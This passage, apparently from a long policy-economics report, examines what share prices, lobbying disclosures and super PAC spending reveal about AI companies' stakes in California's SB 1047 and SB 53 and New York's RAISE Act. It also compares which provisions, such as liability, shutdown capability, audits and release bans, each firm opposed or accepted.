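Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch (2015), in *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying*, also found heavy lobbying by companies with opposite interests, but they used greenhouse gas emissions instead of share prices. Their data, the source of the figures for banks and real estate above, cover 3,194 company-years, 460 of which involved climate lobbying. Companies with high emissions were more likely to lobby. Among those that did, the cleanest and dirtiest spent the most, after allowing for size, debt, industry and other differences. In 2008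 Exxon Mobil spent $29 million and PG&E spent $27 million, although Exxon emitted about 70 times as much. PG&E openly supported cap-and-trade, and in 2009 it left the US Chamber of Commerce over the Chamber's opposition to carbon regulation.

The U shape is weaker evidence than the comparison of Exxon and PG&E suggests. The curve is lowest at about 0.8 million tons of emissions, and the paper's sector figures imply that at least three-quarters of the 460 lobbying observations are above that level. These include every utility, so even PG&E, at 4.3 million tons, is on the side of the curve where spending rises with emissions. The finding that spending also rises as companies get cleaner therefore depends on at most a quarter of the observations.

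Delmas and colleagues also had to infer each company's position from its emissions, because lobbying reports do not disclose it. Emissions are a poor guide to which companies the bill would have helped. General Electric emitted almost three times as much as Boeing in their data, but investors expected the bill to help General Electric and hurt Boeing. The share-price evidence is stronger because it does not depend on guessing which companies count as clean.

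### Share prices and AI rules

Meng and Rode suggested that researchers could use their method in other policy areas. It is difficult to apply to frontier AI because OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies throughout the debates over SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Private companies get a new valuation when they raise money, and funding rounds may be months apart, so there is no daily price to compare with a bill's changing odds of passing. Going public would help only with rules that lawmakers consider after the listing. Private companies were a smaller problem for Waxman–Markey because listed companies accounted for about 86 percent of the lobbying, according to McMahon.

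Other leading developers belong to large listed companies, such as Google's parent Alphabet, whose share prices a safety rule would hardly affect. Suppose a rule would cost a $2 trillion company $500 million. That is 0.025 percent of its value, so a 20-percentage-point rise in the probability of passage should lower its share price by 0.005 percent. An ordinary daily movement of 1 percent is 200 times as large. A researcher might detect an effect this small by averaging over hundreds of companies, but laws on frontier developers cover only a handful.

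A study of share prices around the SB 1047 veto would face both difficulties and a smaller timing problem. Newsom announced the veto on a Sunday, when stock markets were closed, so Monday's prices also reflected everything else that had happened since Friday. Similarly, Meng left the House vote on Waxman–Markey out of the five main events because the betting odds responded to it over a weekend.

The available event studies of AI regulation mostly measure its effect on companies that use AI. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, Chen, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied share prices around the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Companies that had both a large EU presence and fast hiring of AI staff earned higher returns when the Commission announced the proposal. The effect was stronger for companies with compliance experience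 and for companies with high-risk AI, the category that carried most of the proposal's obligations. Differences in size, foreign business or lobbying did not explain the effect.

Chen, Wang and Zhou take this as a sign that investors value experience with EU regulation. The result also fits the theory that a costly rule can help the companies best able to bear it. They found that such companies later earned a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their competitors had a smaller presence there. But higher returns for one group of companies than for another do not show whether the proposal was costly overall. The 2021 proposal also predates the Act's obligations for GPAI models, so the result offers little evidence about frontier developers.

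A cleaner event came on March 31, 2023, when Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from operating in the country. Investors had no warning, so the ban cannot have affected prices beforehand. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could do or assist with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Those Italian companies lost about 9 percent of their value over the four weeks of the ban.

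These figures do not include OpenAI's own loss. To get the service back, OpenAI introduced an age check and let Europeans object to the use of their personal data in training, and these changes were probably modest. The share prices measured what customers lost without the product, so the 9 percent is not an estimate of the cost of complying with the authority's demands. Bertomeu and colleagues also found no notable rebound in the two months after the service returned. They suggest that investors were still worried about future regulation, in which case the ban did not cause all of the fall.

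Listed companies that depend on AI could also stand in for the private developers. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) ranks companies by how closely their shares follow a measure based on AI use. The most sensitive companies outperformed the least sensitive by a wider margin around major model releases from five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher could measure how the same companies' shares respond when the odds of a safety bill change. This would estimate the bill's effect on the AI economy as a whole, which could hide opposite effects on a developer and its competitors. It would also be hard to decide what counts as a normal market movement, because AI companies now make up much of the main stock indexes. Meng had a similar worry about a climate bill that would affect the whole economy, and used low-carbon industries as a comparison group.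 It is hard to think of an equivalent group of large companies that AI does not affect.

Share prices could even rise when a costly rule passes. *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Shen, 2025) found that when regulation is uncertain, investors expect higher returns from companies exposed to AI and so pay less for their shares. A law that removes the uncertainty could lift share prices while raising companies' costs, and an event study would measure only the net effect.

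## What AI lobbying and campaign spending records show

OpenAI and Anthropic had no share prices that could move with a safety bill's chances of passing, so outsiders often judge what the two companies had at stake by their political spending. Much of that spending is public, and it has risen fast. But lawmakers wrote the disclosure rules to show who is trying to influence the government, and a company seldom has to report how much it spent on one bill or which side it took.

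### What companies have to disclose

The U.S. Lobbying Disclosure Act requires quarterly reports. Outside lobbying firms report their income from each client, and companies with their own lobbyists report their total lobbying expenses. Both list the subjects they lobbied on, often with bill numbers. But as in the reports on Waxman–Markey, each filing gives one total for the whole list and does not include the filer's position.

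The act's definition of lobbying excludes much work that has the same purpose. A company need not register an employee who spends less than 20 percent of their time on lobbying, and advertising aimed at the public does not count. The reporting form also lets companies use the tax code's definition, which includes both such advertising and the lobbying of state governments, so two companies' totals may cover different activities. Fees for advice can go unreported. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of TurbineOne, a defense AI company that works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on its messaging. Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so it does not disclose the fees.

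California also requires quarterly reports from organizations that hire lobbyists. CalMatters (2025), a news site that covers the state government, analyzed the 2024 reports and found a record total of about $540 million. The true total is lower because when a company pays a trade association to lobby, both report the money. Lobbyists do not have to disclose which offices they met with or which lobbyist worked on which bill. Some of the spending has no connection to legislation. PacifiCorp, an electric utility, reported more than $13.4 million while lobbying for a rate increase, and took no public position on any bill that year.

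The EU Transparency Register covers organizations that try to influence the European Commission, Parliament and Council. A registered company estimates its yearly lobbying costs as a range, and lists its staff numbers and the EU laws and proposals it works on. Because the range covers all of this work, the register can show that a company lobbied on the AI Act, but not how much it spent on the Act.

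American campaign finance filings are more informative in one respect, because a super PAC has to report which candidate it is spending for or against. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It also has to name its donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, uses Federal Election Commission filings to track this spending. Its *About This Tracker* describes the method, which is to track a list of committees with known ties to the AI industry and match individual donors to AI companies by their employer. Any such total depends on which committees the compiler counts as AI money.

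### Federal lobbying totals

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. That was 61 percent more than a year earlier and 23 percent more than in the previous quarter. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

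The trend is more certain than the amounts. POGO's percentages imply that the companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the figures in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) add up to $4.4 million: $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI. The higher total may count some money twice by adding outside firms' reports to the companies' own, which already include payments to those firms.

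*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company. It had spent $5.8 million in the same quarter a year earlier (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). Between those two quarters, SB 53 took effect and New York enacted the RAISE Act. Meta also develops large AI models, so if new AI rules were driving the increase in spending at OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta's spending should probably have risen by more than that. A more likely explanation is that Meta already had a large lobbying operation, while the younger companies are still building theirs. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in all of 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026).

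Broader lobbying totals have grown more slowly. Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted $41.8 million in federal lobbying by 11 large technology companies and their trade associations in the first half of 2026, up 10 percent from a year earlier.

Bloomberg Government arrived at a much larger figure, almost $130 million in 2025, by counting what outside lobbying firms earned from AI-related work. This total leaves out reports that companies file on their own behalf, but it includes the whole fee when a firm's report mentions AI along with other subjects. The search keywords also included "smart glasses", "internet of things" and "autonomous car", which have little to do with frontier developers.

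The $130 million also includes money from AI companies' opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection for its members, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did. Using the $130 million to measure the AI industry's resistance to regulation would therefore mean counting spending by music groups that want more regulation.

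### What the federal money was for

Even a total for a single company covers many subjects. Anthropic's filings for the second quarter of 2026 included export controls, cybersecurity, safety standards, defense procurement, AI in health care and funding for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program. Stan also lists copyright and cloud computing among the subjects that Anthropic and OpenAI reported. If Anthropic had divided its $1.97 million equally among these eight subjects, it would have spent about $250,000 on safety standards. The real amount could be anywhere from almost nothing to most of the total.

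Some of the other subjects could easily explain a large increase. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, and its models went offline while the company tried to negotiate. Anthropic had also been in a dispute with the government over military use of its models. Either would give a company good reason to hire lobbyists, even without a proposed safety bill. Nvidia's main concern is often whether it can sell chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reports that one of Nvidia's lobbying firms disclosed work on international trade in semiconductors. Another lobbyist who represents Nvidia described the effort to get data centers built as "hand-to-hand combat". According to Gold, the AI labs also lobbied on antitrust in the third quarter.

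Large technology companies have even more reasons to lobby. Axios listed content moderation, digital taxes, trade, privacy and online safety among the subjects they lobbied on in 2025. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) linked their lobbying in early 2026 to court defeats in Los Angeles and New Mexico over harm to children.

Even a separate total for AI regulation would cover more than safety rules. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of which aim to reduce harms from the technology. Federal reports are also a poor source for spending on SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because companies disclose lobbying in Sacramento and Albany in state filings. The exception is lobbying Congress to override state AI laws, which may appear in federal records under a bill that doesn't mention those laws.

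### Google's record quarter in California

Google reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July through September 2024, the quarter in which the legislature passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it. Google had publicly opposed the bill. The company had never spent more in the state in a single quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). It had averaged about $261,000 a quarter in the first half of the year, according to CalMatters (2024). On its face, the increase looks like strong evidence that SB 1047 would have been very costly.

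Most of the money, however, went toward opposing two bills that would have made large technology platforms pay for news. One, AB 886, could have cost Google tens of millions of dollars or more a year. The sponsor of the other, Senator Steve Glazer, estimated that it would raise $500 million a year from the platforms. Google paid $7 million to the Computer & Communications Industry Association and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association, and both ran advertisements against the news bills. That leaves about $950,000 for everything else.

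Google's filing covered more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several state agencies, and did not break down the spending among them. The remaining $950,000 therefore also paid for Google's usual lobbying and for whatever direct lobbying it did on the news bills. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told CalMatters that Google's lobbying seemed to focus more on the news legislation. He said its campaign against his bill was "much more online and on social media" and not "a tidal wave of activity" in the Capitol.

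The table shows how much the choice of method matters. It uses the earlier formula for inferring a stake from spending, L = (x + k)/a, with k = $1 million and a = 0.02. These values are invented, so only the differences between the rows are meaningful.

| How the observer assigns the money | Spending on SB 1047 | Implied stake |
|---|---|---|
| All of it to SB 1047 | $10.7 million | $585 million |
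| All of it except the payments to the two associations | $950,000 | $98 million |
| An equal share of the total for each of 30 bills | $357,000 | $68 million |
| An equal share for each bill, leaving out the two payments | $32,000 | $52 million |

All four rows start from the same filing, but the first is more than ten times the last. The last is barely above the $50 million that a company could have at stake without spending anything. The $950,000 is not a firm upper limit, because the two associations may have used a little of Google's money against SB 1047, and a social media campaign might not appear in the lobbying report.

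The case partly supports using lobbying as a proxy. As the simple theory implies, Google spent a record amount when it faced AB 886, which would have charged it a great deal of money. In August 2024 Google agreed to a deal that included $55 million over five years for a fund for local newsrooms, and the bill went no further. Glazer described the company's spending as "a reflection of the cheaper alternative". If he was right, the jump reflected a large stake in AB 886 rather than SB 1047.

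Other companies' filings for the same quarter fit the theory of free riding. Amazon and Meta would also have had to pay for news. Amazon spent about $918,000, its highest quarterly total on record, and Meta about $366,000. A reader comparing the three filings might conclude that the bills hardly concerned Meta, even though it had threatened to remove news from Facebook and Instagram if it had to pay.

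Campaign donations do not help distinguish the fight over SB 1047 from the fight over the news bills. On September 13, 2024, Google gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor. The legislature had adjourned two weeks earlier, so the money could not have influenced any legislator's vote on these bills that year.

### Campaign money on both sides

AI companies and their backers have spent far more on elections than on federal lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in donations to super PACs and secretive nonprofits ahead of the 2026 midterms. The donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, but also Anthropic, so the figure is not a total for opposition to AI rules.

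Two networks dominate the spending. The figures in the table come from the tracker run by Citation Needed, technology writer Molly White's newsletter, and cover the period to July 2026.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; Brockman and his wife | Anthropic |
| Stated aim | One federal framework that would override stricter state rules | Stronger AI regulation and safety guardrails |
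| Raised by its super PACs | $75.8 million | $9.2 million |
| Spent on races | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |
| Affiliated nonprofit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Public First's super PACs appear to have spent more than twice what they raised. This may be partly because committees have to report large election spending within a day but report donations less often. The super PACs' filings understate the money behind the network. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, announced at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The public cannot check that total against a list of donors.

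Anthropic announced a $20 million contribution to Public First Action in February 2026, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Public First Action is a nonprofit that opposes federal attempts to freeze state AI laws without adequate federal safeguards. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that Anthropic restricted the money to policy education, so adding the whole $20 million to the campaign spending of Public First Action's network would overstate that spending.

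The two sides spent similar amounts in the first half of the year. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) uses Transformer's tracker to put spending at nearly $28 million by committees that favor safety rules and $22 million by those that want lighter regulation. Citation Needed's figures instead put Leading the Future, which is on the lighter-regulation side, slightly ahead. Both sets of figures contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

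### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two sides spent more on the race of Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, than on any other. In the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, while super PACs that favor safety rules spent $19 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won 39 percent of the vote.

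Of all the entries in the spending records, the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores looks most like a direct response to an AI safety law. The network spent its other $16.5 million or so supporting candidates. There were 28 of them, according to a CNBC article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office (2026), which makes the average about $600,000 each, less than a tenth of what the network spent against Bores.

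Still, the $8 million does not measure what the RAISE Act would cost. Hochul had signed the act six months before the primary, and beating Bores could not repeal it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out that Lasher had co-sponsored the act too. After the election, he promised to pursue much the same AI agenda. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". On that view, Leading the Future was paying partly to discourage future laws, which a donor might find worth millions even if the RAISE Act itself cost almost nothing to obey.

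It is also unclear whether the money worked. According to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, a super PAC funded by former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help Lasher, whom Rogelberg describes as the expected winner. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favors safety rules, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future began its attacks, and that the backlash nearly elected him. Calvin has an obvious interest in that interpretation, though others in the race also had little reason to be neutral.

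After the primaries, the AI networks seem to have avoided close races. An analysis by The Intercept, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Supporting likely winners is a sensible way to gain friends in Congress, but it reveals little about any particular rule. The same analysis found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges violates disclosure rules.

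White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. Her $250 million total combines the two industries, so it overstates what AI companies and investors spent. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that the AI super PACs also lost the general election race on which they had bet the most.

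### What a rise in spending means

AI money backs both sides of the regulation debate, so a rise in the total does not show whether opposition is growing. In Rogelberg's figures for the first half of 2026, counting all $50 million as opposition would overstate opposition spending by more than a factor of two. Subtracting one side from the other would leave $6 million in favor of regulation, which could be misread as the industry welcoming new rules when it is divided.

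Donations supporting stricter rules are not evidence that those rules are cheap, either, because a donor may expect them to cost its competitors more. Citation Needed notes that critics have accused Anthropic of pushing policies that would benefit its own business. Anthropic's donation is just as consistent with sincere concern about safety, and the records provide no way to tell the two motives apart.

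Each side can also spend more because the other does. Kovacevich argued that Leading the Future's founders created it in response to Anthropic's involvement in AI legislation. Public First's founders then set up their network in response to Leading the Future. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days in June, which its organizers attributed to a backlash against the rival network's spending. Because each side has reasons to match the other, total spending could keep rising for years even if the rules and their costs stayed the same.

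Lobbying intensity can be judged against a company's usual lobbying or against its size, and here the two comparisons give opposite results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent 61 percent more on lobbying than a year earlier. But Campaign Legal Center puts the revenue of the American AI market at about $41 billion in 2025, and reports that by some measures it had already passed $100 billion in 2026. If those figures are even roughly comparable, the market more than doubled and the three companies' lobbying shrank relative to it. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Stan suggests that they wanted a friendly reception in Washington first.

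A sudden jump in one company's lobbying spending in one legislature is more useful than an industry total, as long as other evidence shows what the money was spent on. Google's filing showed the jump and the payments to the two associations. CalMatters could connect most of the money to the news bills only because the associations had run public advertisements and legislators were willing to talk. For SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the closest evidence of this kind is what companies and their trade groups wrote to legislators about particular clauses, which at least shows which side they were on.

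## Which provisions firms fought in California and New York

Companies wrote to legislators or made public statements about three bills with similar aims but different final rules. SB 1047 reached Newsom in 2024 with liability for harm, outside audits and a ban on releasing dangerous models. SB 53 reached him a year later with none of these. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a ban on dangerous releases, then removed the ban after Hochul had signed the act. Some opponents softened their positions as the rules became less strict and others did not, which helps show which provisions mattered to whom.

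### What each bill required

The table relies on Gluck for the two California bills. For New York, it uses the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the legislature passed in June 2025, and the Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the replacement that Hochul signed in March 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
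|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | Developers could share it | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| Shutdown | Full shutdown capability before training starts | None | None | None |
| Outside audits | Every year | None | None | None |
| Limits on release | No release that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | Same ban as SB 1047 | No ban, but developers must register |
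| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The liability clause in SB 1047 concerned harm that someone else causes with a developer's model. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the bill as clarifying tort law, the law on compensation for injuries, so that a developer might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse. The developer's share would depend on the quality of its safety protocol, its written plan for preventing catastrophes.

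The penalties differ by more than the table shows. SB 1047 covered models that cost over $100 million to train, so its maximum for a first violation started at about $10 million and rose with training cost. For a $1 billion training run, it would have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. New York's original penalties of $10 million and $30 million match those SB 1047 would have set for a $100 million model.

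Accounts of the RAISE Act disagree about audits. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists an annual audit and whistleblower protection among the clauses that the 2026 amendments removed, but neither was in the text the legislature passed. The summary's definition of a covered developer matches the bill as first introduced, so Cooley probably worked from an early draft. Relying on the summary would mean crediting the final round of negotiations with removing clauses that were already gone.

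### How SB 1047 changed, and who opposed it

The first version of SB 1047 would have required much more than the one Newsom vetoed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analyzed the March 2024 text, under which a developer had to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties. The developer's officers had to certify the answer under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not rule out these capabilities had to install safeguards, including a shutdown mechanism, and delay training while an unreasonable risk remained. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance and reviewed the certifications. Cloud providers would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

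Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee in July that it did not support the bill but would if the committee adopted Anthropic's amendments. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a developer for large penalties when nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic wanted companies to write their own safety protocols and the state to police only whether companies published those protocols and described them honestly. It also wanted the bill to drop the Frontier Model Division and the rules on cloud customers and on pricing.

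Anthropic proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its protocol fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to the harm.

The committee adopted many of these changes in August. It dropped the Division and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred, though the attorney general could still seek a court order then. On August 21 Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It called the compliance burden feasible for companies like itself, but still disliked the 72-hour reporting deadline, the breadth of the whistleblower clause and the attorney general's remaining power to seek such orders.

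On the same day, a week after the amendments, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because doing so raises national security issues. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision". He was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the state's enforcement role only to argue that federal agencies should handle such things.

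The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reports that Google told lawmakers the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). But Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, posted on X in August that California should probably pass the bill.

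Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, made the longest case against the bill in 14 pages sent to Wiener. The firm objected to the perjury clause, new civil liability, the shutdown requirement, the bill's vagueness and its effect on open models.

By the end, 165 companies and organizations had registered their opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Opposition also grew in the state Senate, which approved the bill 32–1 in May and 29–9 in August, when it returned from the Assembly, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The August version was weaker in most respects, although the Assembly had added the audits, so the rise in votes against the bill did not mean that it had become stricter.

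### The industry's case and the sponsors' reply

Much of the case against SB 1047 concerned legal uncertainty. The July version required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, and Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill's only explanation of this term was that it did not mean certainty. Meta argued that no accepted benchmarks existed for the required safety tests. Anthropic agreed that the science was immature. Its own safety policy had taken months to write, and applying it to a product launch had still exposed many ambiguities. A company that can't tell what a rule requires may spend too much on compliance, delay releases or need more legal advice, even if nobody ever sues.

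The perjury clause made the uncertainty more alarming. The startup incubator Y Combinator warned in a letter signed by more than 130 founders that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Wiener disputed this because the clause punished only lying. Andreessen Horowitz made a better version of the argument, saying that officers would have to swear to judgments about how likely and severe a harm might be. Lawyers would then tell them to list every conceivable risk, the firm argued, which would make the certificates less informative.

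Open models raised a separate problem, because anyone can copy and modify a model once a company publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Meta, which had released its Llama models this way, argued that developers would stop doing so if the law could hold them responsible for what others did with the copies. The shutdown requirement was also a problem, since a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Wiener said the requirement applied only to models in the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the July text included this limit only for modified versions, not for the original model.

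Ion Stoica, a computer scientist who cofounded the software company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, and the best open models are now Chinese anyway. If he had signed it, many people would have blamed it for the Chinese lead.

The third complaint was that the bill would hurt startups. Wiener responded by pointing to its $100 million threshold for training costs. Andreessen Horowitz called the threshold "largely meaningless," saying that startups' training costs routinely exceeded it. But its evidence was that many startups had raised more than $100 million from investors, and a company can spend that money on many things besides training one model. Its stronger point was that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, so a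 fixed threshold in computing power would cover more companies over time.

Opponents also predicted that companies would leave the state. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company serving Californians. He said the industry had made the same prediction about California's 2018 privacy law, and companies had stayed. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill did not reach developers in other states, so companies could escape it by leaving California. In the same letter, it argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened interstate commerce. Lawyers often offer alternative arguments, but these two are in tension. A company that believed the first would have expected the bill to cost it no more than a move.

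Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, an advocacy group that cosponsored the bill, explained the intensity of the fight by telling The Markup that "liability is alien to tech" and that companies feared being held to the standards of other industries. The letters partly fit this explanation, but it was also more useful for a sponsor to say that opponents feared responsibility than that they found the bill's definitions vague.

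### What changed with SB 53

SB 53 gave Anthropic almost everything it had requested in July 2024. Developers write their own frameworks, and the state polices whether they publish them, describe them honestly and follow them. The reporting deadline is 15 days, as Anthropic had proposed. Whistleblower protection covers employees in safety roles but not contractors, and the law creates no new regulator. The main request it left out was shared liability after a catastrophe. Wiener's office stressed in a press release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, that SB 53 created no new liability for harm caused by AI.

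The bill lost several clauses in the legislature. The San Francisco Public Press compared the drafts and found that a July version had maximum fines of $10 million and required outside audits. The audit requirement was dropped in the last weeks, even though the expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto had recommended outside auditing. Another late change made theft of a model's weights reportable only if it led to injury or death. Wiener's staff said they were unable to answer when asked who had requested particular edits. A spokesperson said that Anthropic had given technical assistance and that Wiener had talked with TechNet, a trade group, but this does not establish who wanted the audit requirement removed.

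Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The endorsement fits poorly with Anthropic's warning to Newsom a year earlier that a law with only transparency requirements might let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk only public disapproval. Anthropic had also urged stronger incentives, such as liability. SB 53 adds little to transparency requirements beyond a fine for developers that ignore their own frameworks, which they can make as undemanding as they like.

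Anthropic's support for the law is better evidence than Meta's, because Anthropic gave it while legislators could still change the bill. Meta called the law "a positive step", which looks like a large change from its position on SB 1047. But KQED reported the comment on the day Newsom signed, when opposition could no longer change the outcome and Meta had nothing to lose by praising the law. The San Francisco Public Press noted that Meta had also launched a super PAC to resist AI regulation.

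Google, which had attacked SB 1047, took no public position on SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat any company that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with the state's rules. The request concerned duplication, not what SB 53 required.

Trade groups' positions hardly changed between SB 1047 and SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group all opposed SB 53, and their objections to its quarterly risk reports and whistleblower rules show that some businesses will fight paperwork as well. The Senate passed SB 53 by 29–8, almost the same margin as SB 1047, though SB 53 demanded far less.

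### The RAISE Act and its ban on dangerous releases

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 fell between the two California bills in strictness. It created no right for injured people to sue and required no audits or shutdown mechanism. But it said a developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could ask a court to enforce the ban. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* described the ban as a way to make companies act on their own test results, since a developer whose tests found such a risk could not release the model.

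The Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, two technology trade groups, urged Hochul to veto the bill. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that Andreessen Horowitz supports, paid lobbyists and ran advertisements against it. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill with Bores, said he had not seen such intense lobbying since his bill on children and social media two years earlier.

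The large developers were less visible. Bores told Transformer that he had sent a draft to the top AI companies a year earlier and some responded with "very substantive engagement". He said that others, particularly Californian venture capital groups, declined to suggest edits and then spent heavily to kill the bill. Bores was fighting hard for the bill at the time and had good reason to portray its opponents as unreasonable, but his account fits the public record of who paid for the campaign.

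Hochul signed the act on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent and dropped the attorney general's power to seek a court order. They also removed a duty to record tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and adopted California's narrower definition of the incidents that developers must report.

Much of what the amendments added was paperwork. Developers must now publish a transparency report with each new model and send the state summaries of their assessments of internal risks, normally every three months. The registration scheme requires large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their major owners and renew it every two years. A developer that operates without a current statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is a small sum for a company with more than $500 million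 in revenue, the threshold for these duties. The statement is a condition for operating in New York, but a company can meet that condition by filling in a form, regardless of how dangerous its model is.

If the industry shaped these amendments, it accepted requirements for forms and reports to remove the ban and the large fines. But Hochul may have wanted to match California's law for her own reasons, and the changes made the two texts so similar that a company can mostly use one compliance program for both.

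### Liability, release and paperwork

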